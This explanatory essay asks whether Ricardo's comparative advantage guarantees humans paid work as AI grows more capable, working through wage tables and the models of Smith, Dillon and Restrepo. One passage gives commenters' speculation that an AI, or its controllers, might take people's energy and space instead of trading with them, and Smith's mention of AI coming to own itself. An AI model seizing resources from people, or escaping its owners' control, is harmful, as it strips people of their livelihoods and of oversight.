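# Limits of the comparative advantage argument for predicting the economic behaviour of advanced AI systems

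## What comparative advantage says and what it assumes

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Each gains by concentrating on the goods it can produce while giving up the least of other goods, and buying the rest. The English economist David Ricardo described the principle in 1817 for trade between countries, and economists have since applied it to firms and individual workers. Some economists and commentators now argue that even if artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to outdo people at every task, comparative advantage will still leave people with work to do and things to sell.

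Economists hold the principle of comparative advantage in high regard. Morales Meoqui (2023) retells the story of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Some thirty years later, Samuelson could think only of comparative advantage. Like a theorem, though, the principle is true given certain conditions, and anyone who applies it to a new case has to check that those conditions hold there.

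### Ricardo's example

Ricardo's example in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* has two countries, England and Portugal, and two goods, cloth and wine. England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, here called one "lot", and 120 men for a year to make one lot of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for a year to make the same lot of cloth and 80 to make the same lot of wine.

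| | Men needed for a lot of cloth | Men needed for a lot of wine | Wine forgone per lot of cloth | Cloth forgone per lot of wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 0.89 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it produces either one with fewer resources than England needs. It may still gain by importing one of them, because the workers who would make it could make the other instead. The opportunity cost of something is the value of the best alternative use of the resources spent on it, and in this example the alternative to making cloth is making wine. The 100 Englishmen who spend a year making one lot of cloth could instead have made 100/120 of a lot of wine, or about 0.83. The 90 Portuguese who would make the same cloth could have made 90/80 lots, or 1.125. Making cloth in England therefore takes more labour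 than in Portugal but means giving up less wine.

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than the other producer, regardless of which is better in absolute terms. England has a comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal has one in wine. Neither can have it in both goods, because the last two columns of the table are reciprocals, so the country with the lower opportunity cost for cloth must have the higher one for wine.

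People often compare the wrong pair of costs. In *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, Ruffin (2002) approvingly quotes a warning about this from the nineteenth-century economist John Elliot Cairnes. Cairnes wrote that England might raise coal with half the labour France needs, but that this alone would not make it profitable for France to buy English coal. That also depends on what else each country could do with its miners.

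Suppose England and Portugal each want one lot of cloth and one lot of wine. In autarky, meaning without any trade, England spends 220 man-years on the pair and Portugal spends 170. If England instead makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two lots of wine, and they swap one lot for one lot, England spends 200 man-years and Portugal 160. Each country has the same goods as before, with 20 men free in England and 10 in Portugal. If the freed men keep doing the same work, the two countries together produce 2.2 lots of cloth and 2.125 lots of wine, compared with two of each in autarky.

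One for one is only one possible price. The terms of trade are the amount of the other side's goods that a unit of one's own goods buys, and the two countries' opportunity costs set their limits. England will not give up a unit of cloth for less than 0.83 units of wine, since it could get that much by moving its weavers to winemaking. Portugal will not give more than 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth, since it could make the cloth itself by giving up that much wine. At any price strictly between these limits, both countries save labour, and the price determines how much each saves.

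| Wine paid per lot of cloth | Man-years England saves on each lot of wine it imports | Man-years Portugal saves on each lot of cloth it imports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 29.1 | 2 |
| 1.125 | 31.1 | 0 |

Historians disagree about what Ricardo meant his numbers to measure. Textbooks usually take them as the labour needed to make one unit of each good. *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2018) traces this reading to James Mill in 1821. Bernhofen and Brown, like Ruffin, hold that Ricardo meant the labour contained in the particular quantities that the two countries exchange, which would make one lot for one lot Ricardo's own price. Morales Meoqui reports that scholars now generally accept this reading, but he denies that Ricardo wanted to measure gains from trade at all. He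 argues that Ricardo used the numbers to show that labour does not fix the relative value of goods made in different countries. Ricardo did recognise the gain, since he wrote in the same chapter that England "had more cloth and wine" than if it had made both for itself. The arithmetic above holds whether the numbers refer to single units or to the quantities traded.

The argument is not specific to countries. In a footnote, Ricardo applied it to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes, and both men do better if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

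### The guarantee and its limits

Each party does at least as well with trade as without it, because either can decline to trade. England can always go back to making its own wine with 120 men, so it trades only on terms that beat that. Deardorff (2007), in *The Ricardian Model*, a standard modern treatment, distinguishes two outcomes. If the price settles strictly between the two limits, each country specialises completely and is better off. If the price settles at one limit, one country goes on making both goods and neither gains nor loses, while the other country gets the whole gain.

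This guarantee compares trade only with autarky, so it does not protect a country against doing worse than it did last year. Suppose England learns to make its wine with 89 men instead of 120. Its opportunity costs are then practically the same as Portugal's, and the trade stops, as Ricardo said it must when such costs change enough. Portugal again needs 170 man-years to get what it got for 160 through trade. It is no worse off than in autarky, but it has lost its gain from trade. Growth can also hurt the country that grows. In Deardorff's model, a larger workforce in one country, all else equal, harms that country and benefits its partner.

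The principle also fixes relative wages only within a range. For English cloth to sell in Portugal, 100 English wages must come to no more than 90 Portuguese ones. For Portuguese wine to sell in England, 80 Portuguese wages must come to no more than 120 English ones. The English wage must therefore lie between two thirds and nine tenths of the Portuguese wage, and if one lot of cloth trades for one lot of wine, it is exactly four fifths. Absolute advantage plays no part in deciding who makes what, but it does affect wages. The textbook chapter *Technology and International Income Distribution* explains that workers who are more productive in every occupation must earn more.

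If the English were ten times worse at both trades, they would need 1,000 men for the cloth and 1,200 for the wine. Their opportunity costs would not change, so they would still have a comparative advantage in cloth and both countries would still gain from trade, but the English wage would now lie between about 7 and 9 per cent of the Portuguese wage. The step can be repeated any number of times. Ruffin writes that every country has a place in world markets however poor its circumstances of production, provided that real income is high enough for people to survive. That proviso, which he puts in brackets, is not part of the theorem. The subsistence wage, which just buys what a person needs to live, depends on the price of food and shelter, and the English wage can be above or below it, depending on the four labour requirements. In this model trade does not cause a wage that is too low, since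 the English would be poorer still without it. But a guarantee of doing no worse than they would without trade is of little use to people who could not live on what they produce alone.

The same logic extends to more than two goods. Deardorff describes how economists rank goods by the ratio of the labour one country needs to make each good to the labour the other needs. The relative wage then determines which country makes which goods. England makes those for which its lower wages outweigh the extra labour it needs, and Portugal makes the rest. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum published a version with many countries in 2002, which economists can fit to trade data. In their model, a country that imports anything also exports something, because its wage falls, if need be, until some of its goods can compete abroad. So the theory predicts that the weaker side will find something to sell, but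 it assumes that side's wage can fall as far as necessary.

The theory also leaves open how the two countries divide the gain. Demand in both countries determines where the price falls within its limits, and a small country trading with a large one can receive the whole gain. *Technology and International Income Distribution* gives the example of Mexico selling tomatoes to the United States. Mexico cannot supply the whole American market, so some Americans must keep growing tomatoes, and the price has to cover their costs. The gain therefore goes to Mexico. In Ricardo's numbers, if Portugal were too small to meet English demand for wine, a unit of cloth would trade for 0.83 units of wine. Portugal would save 23.3 man-years on each unit of cloth, and England would save nothing.

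A country can gain from trade while some of its people lose. Suranovic writes in *International Trade Theory and Policy* that most trade models have winners and losers, and that the Ricardian model is unusual in showing that everyone could benefit. It can show this because labour is its only input and workers move freely between industries. The textbook chapter *Factor Mobility and Income Redistribution* changes only the second assumption. When workers cannot leave their industry, some of them lose. For example, an English winegrower who cannot weave used to get 1.2 lots of cloth for a lot of wine. At the new price he gets one, a sixth less, while the weaver's cloth buys a fifth more wine than before. England could compensate him out of its overall gain, but trade alone does not ensure that it does. Ricardo also expected foreign trade to shift incomes at home, arguing that cheaper imported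 food would lower wages and raise profits.

### The assumptions

Deardorff and Saylor Academy's *Ricardian Model Assumptions* between them state most of the conditions behind the textbook case. Schumacher (2013), in *Deconstructing the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, a critical article, examines several of the same ones and adds balanced trade. Seven matter for what follows, each with the reason the result needs it:

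- Fixed resources on each side: cloth costs Portugal wine only because the country has a limited number of men, and a man who weaves cannot tend vines at the same time.
- Given technology: the limits of 0.83 and 1.125 come straight from the labour that each good requires, so they move, and may meet, when methods of production change.
- Factors of production (inputs such as labour, land, machines or computing power) that do not cross borders: if English workers and capital could move to Portugal and produce as much there as the Portuguese do, both goods would come from Portugal, which is why Ricardo took care to argue that owners tend to keep their capital at home.
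- Constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the labour yields twice the output: if a lot became cheaper the more lots a country made, the ranking of costs would depend on who already produced most.
- Cheap exchange: freight, bargaining and checking all come out of the gain, and at one lot for one lot Portugal stops buying cloth once they cost it more than 10 man-years a lot.
- Full employment: England gains from giving up wine only if the winegrowers find other work, since otherwise the labour saved is merely labour idle.
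- Secure ownership: a party can fall back on autarky only if nobody can take its land, its tools or its goods, a condition that Deardorff's account of competitive markets takes for granted.

Economists can relax some of these assumptions and keep the main result. If each additional unit of cloth costs more to produce than the last, countries specialise only partly but still gain from trade. Transport costs stop trade in some goods but not others. In the extension by Rudiger Dornbusch, Stanley Fischer and Samuelson that Deardorff summarises, the untraded goods are those whose production costs differ too little between the countries to cover the cost of transport.

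The assumptions of fixed resources and secure ownership are harder to drop. An opportunity cost compares two uses of the same scarce input. A producer that can get more of that input at little extra expense gives up little by making one more thing, however good it is at making something else, and it will buy from a partner only if the partner's price is lower than that expense. Ownership matters because the guaranteed gain from trade is measured against what each party could do alone, and a party whose land and tools can be taken may not be able to do anything alone.

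## The argument that advanced AI will still trade with people

The economics blogger Noah Smith made a widely discussed version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He grants that AI may one day outdo people at every task, but thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

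Smith's first example is Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary he could hire and is also better at everything else his company needs done. He hires a secretary anyway, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from deal-making, which is worth far more. The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc and his hours are limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit on one producer's capacity that does not apply to the other. He thinks the constraint on AI is compute, the computing power that AI systems run on, which people don't need in order to think or lift things. However much compute the world builds, the supply at any one time is limited, and its owners have to choose what to run on it.

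Smith's AI example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026, illustrates that choice with numbers. Suppose a gigaflop (a billion arithmetic operations, standing in here for any fixed amount of compute) produces $1,000 of value when an AI spends it on an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Suppose also that the same gigaflop would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Spending it on the appointment then produces $1,000 less than spending it on engineering, while the doctor has no better use for her hour. Smith gives no figure for her next best option. If it is engineering, and she would produce $20 an hour at it, the possible arrangements are as follows.

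| The gigaflop goes to | The doctor's hour goes to | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Medicine | $2,200 |
| Engineering | Engineering | $2,020 |
| Medicine | Medicine | $1,200 |
| Medicine | Engineering | $1,020 |

In the best arrangement, the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at medicine. The AI gives up $2 of engineering for every dollar of medicine it produces, while she gives up 10 cents, so she has the comparative advantage in medicine.

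Smith has a separate reason for expecting such work to pay well. If AI raises output per person to $10 million a year, he writes, rich people will not hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He expects wealthy customers to bid up the price of whatever work people have a comparative advantage in.

Smith's argument depends on what limits AI. Compute limits AI but not people, whereas energy is a scarce resource that both need. If AI's owners could make more compute just by adding energy, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. In 2026 Smith complained that most readers had missed this condition and thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. He wrote that he had claimed people may keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI and does not limit people. He named two such limits, one on compute itself and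 one on the energy and land that data centres may use, and he now regards the essay as a case for some legal restriction on data centres.

Much of the original text supports him by explaining why the good outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Elsewhere he makes a stronger claim, that no amount of physical abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. The clarification also matters because, if the limit on AI has to come from legislation, the argument is partly a proposal about what governments should do. It works as a forecast only to the extent that they are likely to do it.

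### The premises

Smith does not lay his reasoning out step by step. Together with the conditions he takes over from trade theory without stating them, it needs five premises:

1. Capacity is finite on each side, so that doing one thing means not doing another.
2. Relative productivities differ: AI's lead over people is larger in some tasks than in others.
3. The two sides do not compete for the same scarce inputs.
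4. Exchange costs less than it gains, once each side has counted the trouble of dealing with the other.
5. Each side respects what the other owns, including people's ownership of themselves and their land.

If all five hold, Ricardo's result carries over, and both sides can gain when people work at whatever they are least bad at.

The first premise has to mean more than that compute is finite, because a finite supply could still be large enough to replace the doctor. She keeps her patients only as long as even the last available gigaflop has a more valuable use than treating them. Smith believes it always will, because he thinks AI's opportunity cost rises without limit as society grows richer. In *Comparative advantage and AI*, Simon Lermen objects that developers keep adding chips, so the number of AI workers can't be taken as given the way a country's population can.

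The second premise has good support. Smith's claim that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something is almost right. The exception is a system that does the work of exactly ten people in every occupation. Its opportunity costs would equal a person's, so neither would have a comparative advantage, and a person would be worth a tenth of a machine in every job. Tabarrok (2025) points out in *What About The Horses?* that AI is nowhere near that uniform. It might match 1,000 software engineers but be only twice as good as a human economist. Even people are not interchangeable in this sense. Tabarrok cites an elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers of just under 2. This elasticity measures how readily employers swap one group for the other as relative pay changes, and it would be infinite for perfect substitutes.

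Smith identifies the third premise as the weak one and says it is the one that failed when horses lost out to motor vehicles. He says little about the fourth premise, which Steve Newman disputes in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. For the purposes of the essay, he assumes the fifth premise, that people own the AI and receive its profits, but he lists the possibility that AI will come to own itself among the things worth worrying about.

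### Three predictions

People draw three predictions from these premises: that humans will keep paid work, that AI systems would rather trade with humans than displace them, and that AI developers will specialise in making models and sell access to everyone else. Someone can accept any one of these predictions and reject the other two.

Most defenders of the argument have paid work in mind. In a 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib, Smith's typist becomes a Lancashire weaver of the 1800s, who works twice as fast as his apprentice at everything but leaves him to wind the bobbins. The essay's case rests on time being scarce for people and compute being scarce for AI. Its modern example is the radiologist. Software now reads chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but the compute needed to talk a patient through a diagnosis could be used to read thousands of other scans. The software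 does not recommend treatment at all, however, so part of the radiologist's job security in this example seems to come from an absolute advantage, which lasts only until the software improves.

David Oks, another defender, conflates comparative advantage with complementarity more openly. In a passage that *Why I'm worried about job loss* quotes and responds to, he says the question is whether adding a person to the process can improve what AI produces alone. That is a question about whether people complement AI. Ricardo's result doesn't require complementarity, since the secretary has a job without making Marc any better at typing.

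Labour economists reach the first prediction with formal models of automation. These models rank tasks by how much better machines do them than people, and the wage and the cost of machines then determine which tasks each does. The mathematics is the same as in trade models where relative wages determine which country makes which goods. Even when machines do every task better, people can keep some tasks, because leaving people idle would waste labour that can still produce something. The number of tasks people keep and the wage they earn depend on the rest of the model, and in some versions the wage goes to zero.

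The history of wages also gives some reason for optimism, but it is weaker evidence for comparative advantage than Tabarrok (2025) first took it to be. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, he wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. He noted that wages had risen over the long run even as the effective supply of labour grew greatly, and he credited trade between more and less skilled workers. In his sequel a month later, he withdrew that explanation and attributed the rise mainly to better technology and more capital per worker.

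The prediction that AI systems would sooner trade with people than displace them depends most on the fifth premise, and it assumes that the systems, or whoever controls them, are free to choose. Smith does not argue for this premise. The strongest case for it comes from a commenter under Lermen's essay, who asks why people do not give mosquitoes stored blood in return for an end to biting. The commenter argues that such a deal would take fewer resources than killing every mosquito, and that the obstacle is mosquitoes' inability to make or keep an agreement, which people can do, rather than a difference in power. Anyone who expects better technology to make removal take fewer resources than trade has to explain why it would not reduce the resources needed for trade just as fast. Another commenter replies that an AI would use resources to remove people only once but would have their energy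 and space forever. A third notes that the theorem compares trade only with being left alone, not with taking.

Séb Krier, who leads policy work on AGI at Google DeepMind, comes closest to defending the claim that AI developers will specialise. Speaking for himself in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, he expects a division of labour between developers who make models and firms nearer the customer that fit them to private data, permissions and liability rules. He argues that much local knowledge never gets written down and that very large models are too expensive to use for every small task. He is "definitely not sure", and he allows that Walmart keeps the gains from its size without a layer of businesses reselling its goods. His case depends on whether a developer could gather the local knowledge itself at a reasonable cost, which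 comparative advantage does not settle.

### Having work and earning enough from it

Krier also built a small website to illustrate comparative advantage. It divides work among ten people and ten AI systems to maximise their combined output. Even when the AI systems are vastly better at everything, the people still have work, which Lermen describes as artisan crafts, furniture and therapy for other people. Krier acknowledged in a reply under his announcement that this was not enough to ensure that people flourish.

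Charles Dillon addresses that gap in *On comparative advantage and AGI*. He does not dispute the website's arithmetic, but argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone earns. He notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, even though comparative advantage already operates. He adds that some people with cognitive disabilities in rich countries could earn only well below the legal minimum wage. Everyone would be in their position compared with a sufficiently capable AI.

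In Smith's example, an hour of the doctor's work is worth a fifth as much as a gigaflop of compute in medicine, and a hundredth as much in engineering. No employer will pay her more per hour than the cost of the compute that would do the same work. This limit, the compute-equivalent wage, therefore rises and falls with the rental price of compute, which is the cost of using a unit of compute for a given time.

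| Rental price of a gigaflop | Most she can earn per hour in medicine | Most she can earn per hour in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $20 |
| $500 | $100 | $5 |
| $50 | $10 | $0.50 |
| $5 | $1 | $0.05 |

In the top row she would in fact earn no more than $200, because her appointment is worth only that much. Her comparative advantage in medicine is the same in every row because it depends only on what she and the AI can each produce, but the ceiling on her pay in either job falls by a factor of 400. If she needs $15 an hour to live, medicine cannot support her once a gigaflop rents for less than $75. Commenters on *Four futures for cognitive labor* describe the same outcome, in which people keep their comparative advantage but the work pays less than they need to live, and they refuse it or die out.

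The table favours her by assuming that five of her appointments are as good as one of the AI's. A patient who wants a single appointment gets $800 more value from the AI, so once a gigaflop rents for less than $800, a clinic would choose the AI even if she worked for free. She would have to look for work where quantity can make up for quality.

None of this shows that pay will fall. The goods she buys may get cheaper too, and a commenter on *Why I'm worried about job loss* thinks everything depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. Tabarrok expects technology and capital to raise what people can produce. He also expects that as automated goods get cheaper, people will spend the savings on the least automated ones, as they now do on restaurants and healthcare. He admits that this is "not a mathematical deduction", because people could produce more and still earn less if the price of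 what they make drops faster than their output rises. Smith recommends a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which, by his summary, wages fall suddenly, but not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. He also concedes that doctors and hairdressers with a 10 per cent pay rise will not be content if the owners of AI become quadrillionaires. Every hopeful point here depends on demand, technology or ownership, and comparative advantage would still hold if all of these turned out badly for workers.

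Dillon and Krier later discussed which of these factors would matter most. Dillon also built a model of the market for cognitive work, described in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*. The model sorts tasks into five levels of difficulty, and users can vary AI's abilities, the cost and supply of compute, and how much extra demand lower costs create. In one scenario, human employment is 28 per cent below its baseline by 2030, although pay for the harder work has risen. In another, AI does most of the work by 2040, but people still have full employment and rising wages. In a third, essentially no people work in cognitive jobs by 2034. Compute does not run short in any of these scenarios.

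Dillon offers the model as an aid to intuition, and it should be treated only as that. He guessed most of the compute requirements, from about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that an AI model processes) for an hour of routine work to 10 billion for an hour of frontier research. The model also assumes that AI replaces people in any task it can do more cheaply. Krier objected that the tasks in a job may be hard to separate. If the value of each task depends on how well the others are done, the tasks AI cannot yet do become more valuable, and so do the people who do them. Dillon accepts that this could raise wages and delay replacement, but only until AI can do the whole job for less.

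Dillon thinks most such disagreements are about what AI will be able to do, not about economics, but he and Smith differ over an economic quantity when it comes to compute. Dillon concludes that a shortage of compute would protect jobs only if there were many extremely valuable tasks that each used an enormous amount of it, and he suspects most people's cognitive work needs fairly little compute. Smith's doctor can keep her patients at close to her old pay only if there is enough engineering work worth $2,000 a gigaflop to occupy nearly all the world's compute.

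## What happens when AI capacity can grow

In the comparative advantage argument, each side's capacity is fixed, but Lermen objected that AI developers can keep adding chips. A developer whose model earns more than it costs to run can run more copies of it.

In the comments on Smith's original 2024 post on his newsletter, Noahpinion, two readers argued about whether an AI's owner has to choose between jobs for it. One wrote that nobody would run an AI as a doctor for $100 an hour if it could earn $1,000 trading stocks. The other replied that with cheap energy and hardware the owner could copy the AI and have it do both jobs, just as the owner of a hit song never has to choose between a rich listener and a neighbour. A model, like a song, costs almost nothing to copy, but each copy of the model needs its own compute while it runs. We therefore need to work out what happens to people as the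 number of copies grows, and what happens when each further copy comes at a constant cost.

### People and AI as two countries

In 1977, Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson extended Ricardo's model to a whole range of goods. Their version fits this question if we treat people as one country, AI as the other, and tasks as the goods. An "AI worker" here means one running copy of an AI model together with the compute it needs.

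Each task has a number z between 0 and 1. A(z) is the time an AI worker needs for task z divided by the time a person needs. If an AI worker takes 15 minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour, A(z) is 0.25. The tasks are in order of people's comparative advantage, from the greatest at z = 0, where A(z) is highest, to the least at z = 1.

Let w be the human hourly wage and r the rental price of the compute that runs one AI worker for an hour. A task that takes a person an hour costs w if a person does it and r × A(z) if an AI does it. People therefore do the tasks for which

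w / r ≤ A(z).

Since A(z) falls as z rises, there is a single cut-off. People do everything below it and AI does everything above it.

The cut-off depends on the wage, and the wage depends on demand. Suppose that everyone, including the owners of AI, spends the same amount on every task, and that people do a share s of the tasks. They then receive a share s of all spending. Trade balances when what AI's owners spend on human work equals what people spend on AI's work. With N people and M AI workers, that means s × r × M = (1 − s) × w × N, or

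w / r = [s / (1 − s)] × [M / N].

These two conditions together determine the wage and the cut-off. When M grows, AI's owners have more income and spend part of it on human work. The number of people stays the same, so the human wage rises relative to the price of compute. The higher wage makes AI cheaper than people for some tasks that people used to do, and AI takes over those tasks.

The table applies this to an invented case. A person needs one hour for each task, and A(z) is (1 − z)/2, so AI is twice as fast as people at the task where they do best relative to AI, and more than twice as fast at every other task.

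| AI workers per person | Share of tasks people do | Human wage relative to the price of compute | Human real wage (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.37 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.48 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.498 | 2.70 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | 0.5 | 2.72 |

People's share of total income equals their share of tasks, so it falls from 64 per cent in the first row to half of one per cent in the fourth. Over the same rows, their real wage nearly doubles. An hour's pay never buys less of anything. It buys as much as before of the tasks people still do, and more of the tasks AI already did, because the wage has risen relative to the price of compute. It also buys more of the tasks that move from people to AI, because they move only when AI becomes the cheaper source.

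The gain has a ceiling because if w/r rose above 0.5, AI would be cheaper even at the task where people are relatively best, and nobody would hire a person for anything. In general, the ceiling on w/r is A(0). When w/r is near that ceiling, people get nearly the whole gain from trade, as Mexico does when it sells tomatoes to the United States.

Growth in AI capacity does not by itself refute the argument that people gain from trading with AI. In this model, that growth benefits people even as their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing.

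The model holds AI's abilities constant while AI workers multiply. If AI also got faster at the tasks people still do, the ceiling would fall and people could lose part of what they had gained. Samuelson examined this possibility for trade between countries in 2004. In the extreme case, where AI's lead is the same in every task, an hour's pay buys exactly what it bought without AI, however many AI workers there are. The model also treats people as interchangeable. By the fourth row they all work on just one task in every 200, and anyone who can't switch tasks may end up worse off, like Ricardo's winegrower who cannot weave.

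### When compute has a constant cost

The number of AI workers in the table grows for no stated reason. In reality, people build compute when it is profitable. Suppose anyone can supply another unit of compute at a constant cost, which covers the hardware, the electricity and interest on the money spent. As long as compute rents for more than that, builders profit by adding more, and competition brings the rental price down to the cost. This may take years, depending on how fast people can build chips and power plants.

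People can then earn at most the compute-equivalent wage in their relatively best task, which is A(0) times the cost of compute. Growing demand for compute raises its price, and therefore this limit, when supply is fixed, but if more compute can be produced at a constant cost, supply grows with demand and the limit stays the same.

Smith's doctor can illustrate this. We keep the assumptions that an hour of her work does a fifth of what a gigaflop does in medicine, and that five of her appointments are as good as one of the AI's. We also assume that she pays $1,500 a month in rent, a figure invented for this example, and that her rent does not change when compute gets cheaper.

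| | Compute at $500 | Compute at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most she can earn in an hour | $100 | $10 |
| Price of an AI appointment | $500 | $50 |
| Hours she works to buy an AI appointment | 5 | 5 |
| Hours she works to pay her rent | 15 | 150 |

An hour of her work buys a fifth of an AI appointment at either price, and it also buys as much as before of anything else that needs only compute. If everything she bought were like that, as in the trade model, the fall in her pay would not reduce what she could buy. It hurts her to the extent that she buys things whose prices have not fallen. Land and energy are likely examples, since people and AI both need them.

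Another of Smith's readers correctly objected that a hospital only compares the price of an AI with the price of a doctor, without considering whether the AI could be trading stocks. But the price of the AI already reflects its other uses. If stock traders will pay $900 for an hour of compute, the hospital has to pay $900 as well. The doctor's position therefore depends on whether traders will keep paying $900 once builders are free to add compute for $50 an hour.

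### Whether AI's opportunity cost rises without limit

Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that well-paid jobs can remain plentiful as AI capacity grows, because AI's opportunity cost rises without limit as society grows richer.

He is right that abundance never eliminates comparative advantage. In the trade model, the opportunity cost of one task in terms of another depends only on how long each takes, and A(z) is the same in the first and last rows of the table. But a high wage for the doctor also requires compute to stay expensive.

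The best reader reply to Smith kept the stock-trading example but let the number of AIs grow. If an AI costs a cent an hour to run and makes $1,000 an hour trading stocks, its owner will run more copies. The billionth copy will not make $1,000 an hour, because a billion copies can't take a trillion dollars an hour out of the stock market. Once another trading copy would bring in less than the $100 an hour an AI doctor makes, owners start running AI doctors, and they stop adding those when the last one brings in a cent an hour. People could still compete by charging less than a cent an hour. In Smith's example, engineering is worth $2,000 per gigaflop, but if a gigaflop costs $50 to supply, builders will keep adding compute until the last gigaflop used for engineering is worth $50 too.

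Smith is right that a richer society wants more engineering and more medicine. That demand would raise the price of compute if the supply were fixed, but if more compute can be produced at a constant cost, it raises the quantity instead. His claim therefore also needs the cost of supplying compute to rise without limit. As evidence that it does, he cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and infers that something other than energy is making compute harder to build. But compute can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes Moore's law as a doubling of chip performance about every two years. Over the four years in which the cost of a factory doubles, each chip would become four times as powerful, so if the factory made the same number of chips, the cost of a unit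 of compute would halve.

Smith's claim better describes a shortage of compute. Korinek and Suh consider what happens when an advance suddenly lets AI do many new tasks before anyone has built the compute for them. The first units of compute earn as much as the workers they replace, so all new investment goes into compute. As more is built, wages fall. Once people have left those tasks entirely, wages start to rise again, because everyone now does work that AI cannot do, and the growing output of the automated tasks makes that work more valuable. Meanwhile, the return on compute falls until it matches the return on other capital, though Korinek and Suh note that the shortage may last a long time.

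### Models in which AI can do every task

Labour economists have worked out what follows if AI can eventually do all work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of human work and that the supply of compute grows without bound. Some tasks may need far more compute than others. Restrepo applies the first assumption even to therapy, arguing that a system with enough compute could make up for lacking a human touch.

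He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or doing science, from "accessory" work, which may include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. An economy can keep growing without more accessory work, but if it grows without more bottleneck work, the bottleneck work becomes ever more expensive. His main result is that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. Some accessory work may be left entirely to people, because the compute needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

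Restrepo points out that this doesn't contradict Ricardo's theory, which never required both sides to specialise completely. A large country trading with a small one goes on making both goods. He explains that if AI left some of the bottlenecks to people, the division could not last. AI's part of the work would grow with the supply of compute while the human part stayed the same size, and the shortage of human work would stall growth. It would then be worth using some compute for the human part too.

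Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the economy's output follows a simple formula:

output = p × (Q + H).

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount needed to replace all workers, and p is the output per unit of compute. The contributions of people and machines now add together, whereas before each made the other more productive. A worker earns p times the compute needed to replace her at whichever of her tasks takes the most compute. This is the compute-equivalent wage again, but this derivation doesn't assume two countries or equal spending on every task. People in accessory work that AI does not do earn somewhat less, because there are more of them than the work needs.

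Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to rise with Q, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo gives some idea of how far away this limit is. He takes the world's computing capacity to be 10^21 operations a second, from an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's to be between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the machines' capacity. But he also cites an estimate that machine capacity could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison.

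Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than they were before AI. He imagines moving one per cent of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. Competitive markets already maximise output, so the move cannot raise it. Those workers must therefore earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would produce in the zone. This argument applies the guarantee that trade is no worse than autarky to a whole economy, and it has the same weakness. The economy "before AI" has no compute at all, so the theorem does not rule out wages falling below what people earn in an economy that already has plenty of machines. Restrepo notes that the proof also fails if AI uses up a finite resource that workers need.

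The path to this end state depends on whether compute or technical progress is in short supply. If AI can do the work but there isn't enough compute, it takes over tasks gradually and total wages never fall. If compute is plentiful but automating more tasks requires further technical advances, each advance can suddenly cut some people's pay, and total wages can fall too. People whose work is automated last are paid very well for a while.

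Restrepo's model conflicts with Smith's claim about the value of compute. When compute is the scarce resource, its price in terms of output falls steadily until it reaches a constant. But in a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes every hour of work and every unit of compute more productive. The value of compute then keeps rising, and by the same formula wages should rise with it, though more slowly than output. So the opportunity cost of AI can rise without limit, but this requires better technology and not just more AI.

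In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) asks what changes if physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are hard for computers and logic is easy, the reverse of how they seem to people. Automation costs in Restrepo's model already vary by task, although Bara says Restrepo assumes they are uniform. Bara's contribution is the possibility that some essential physical task has an infinite automation cost, or that the world's compute stops growing. In either case, people can keep a lasting share of income.

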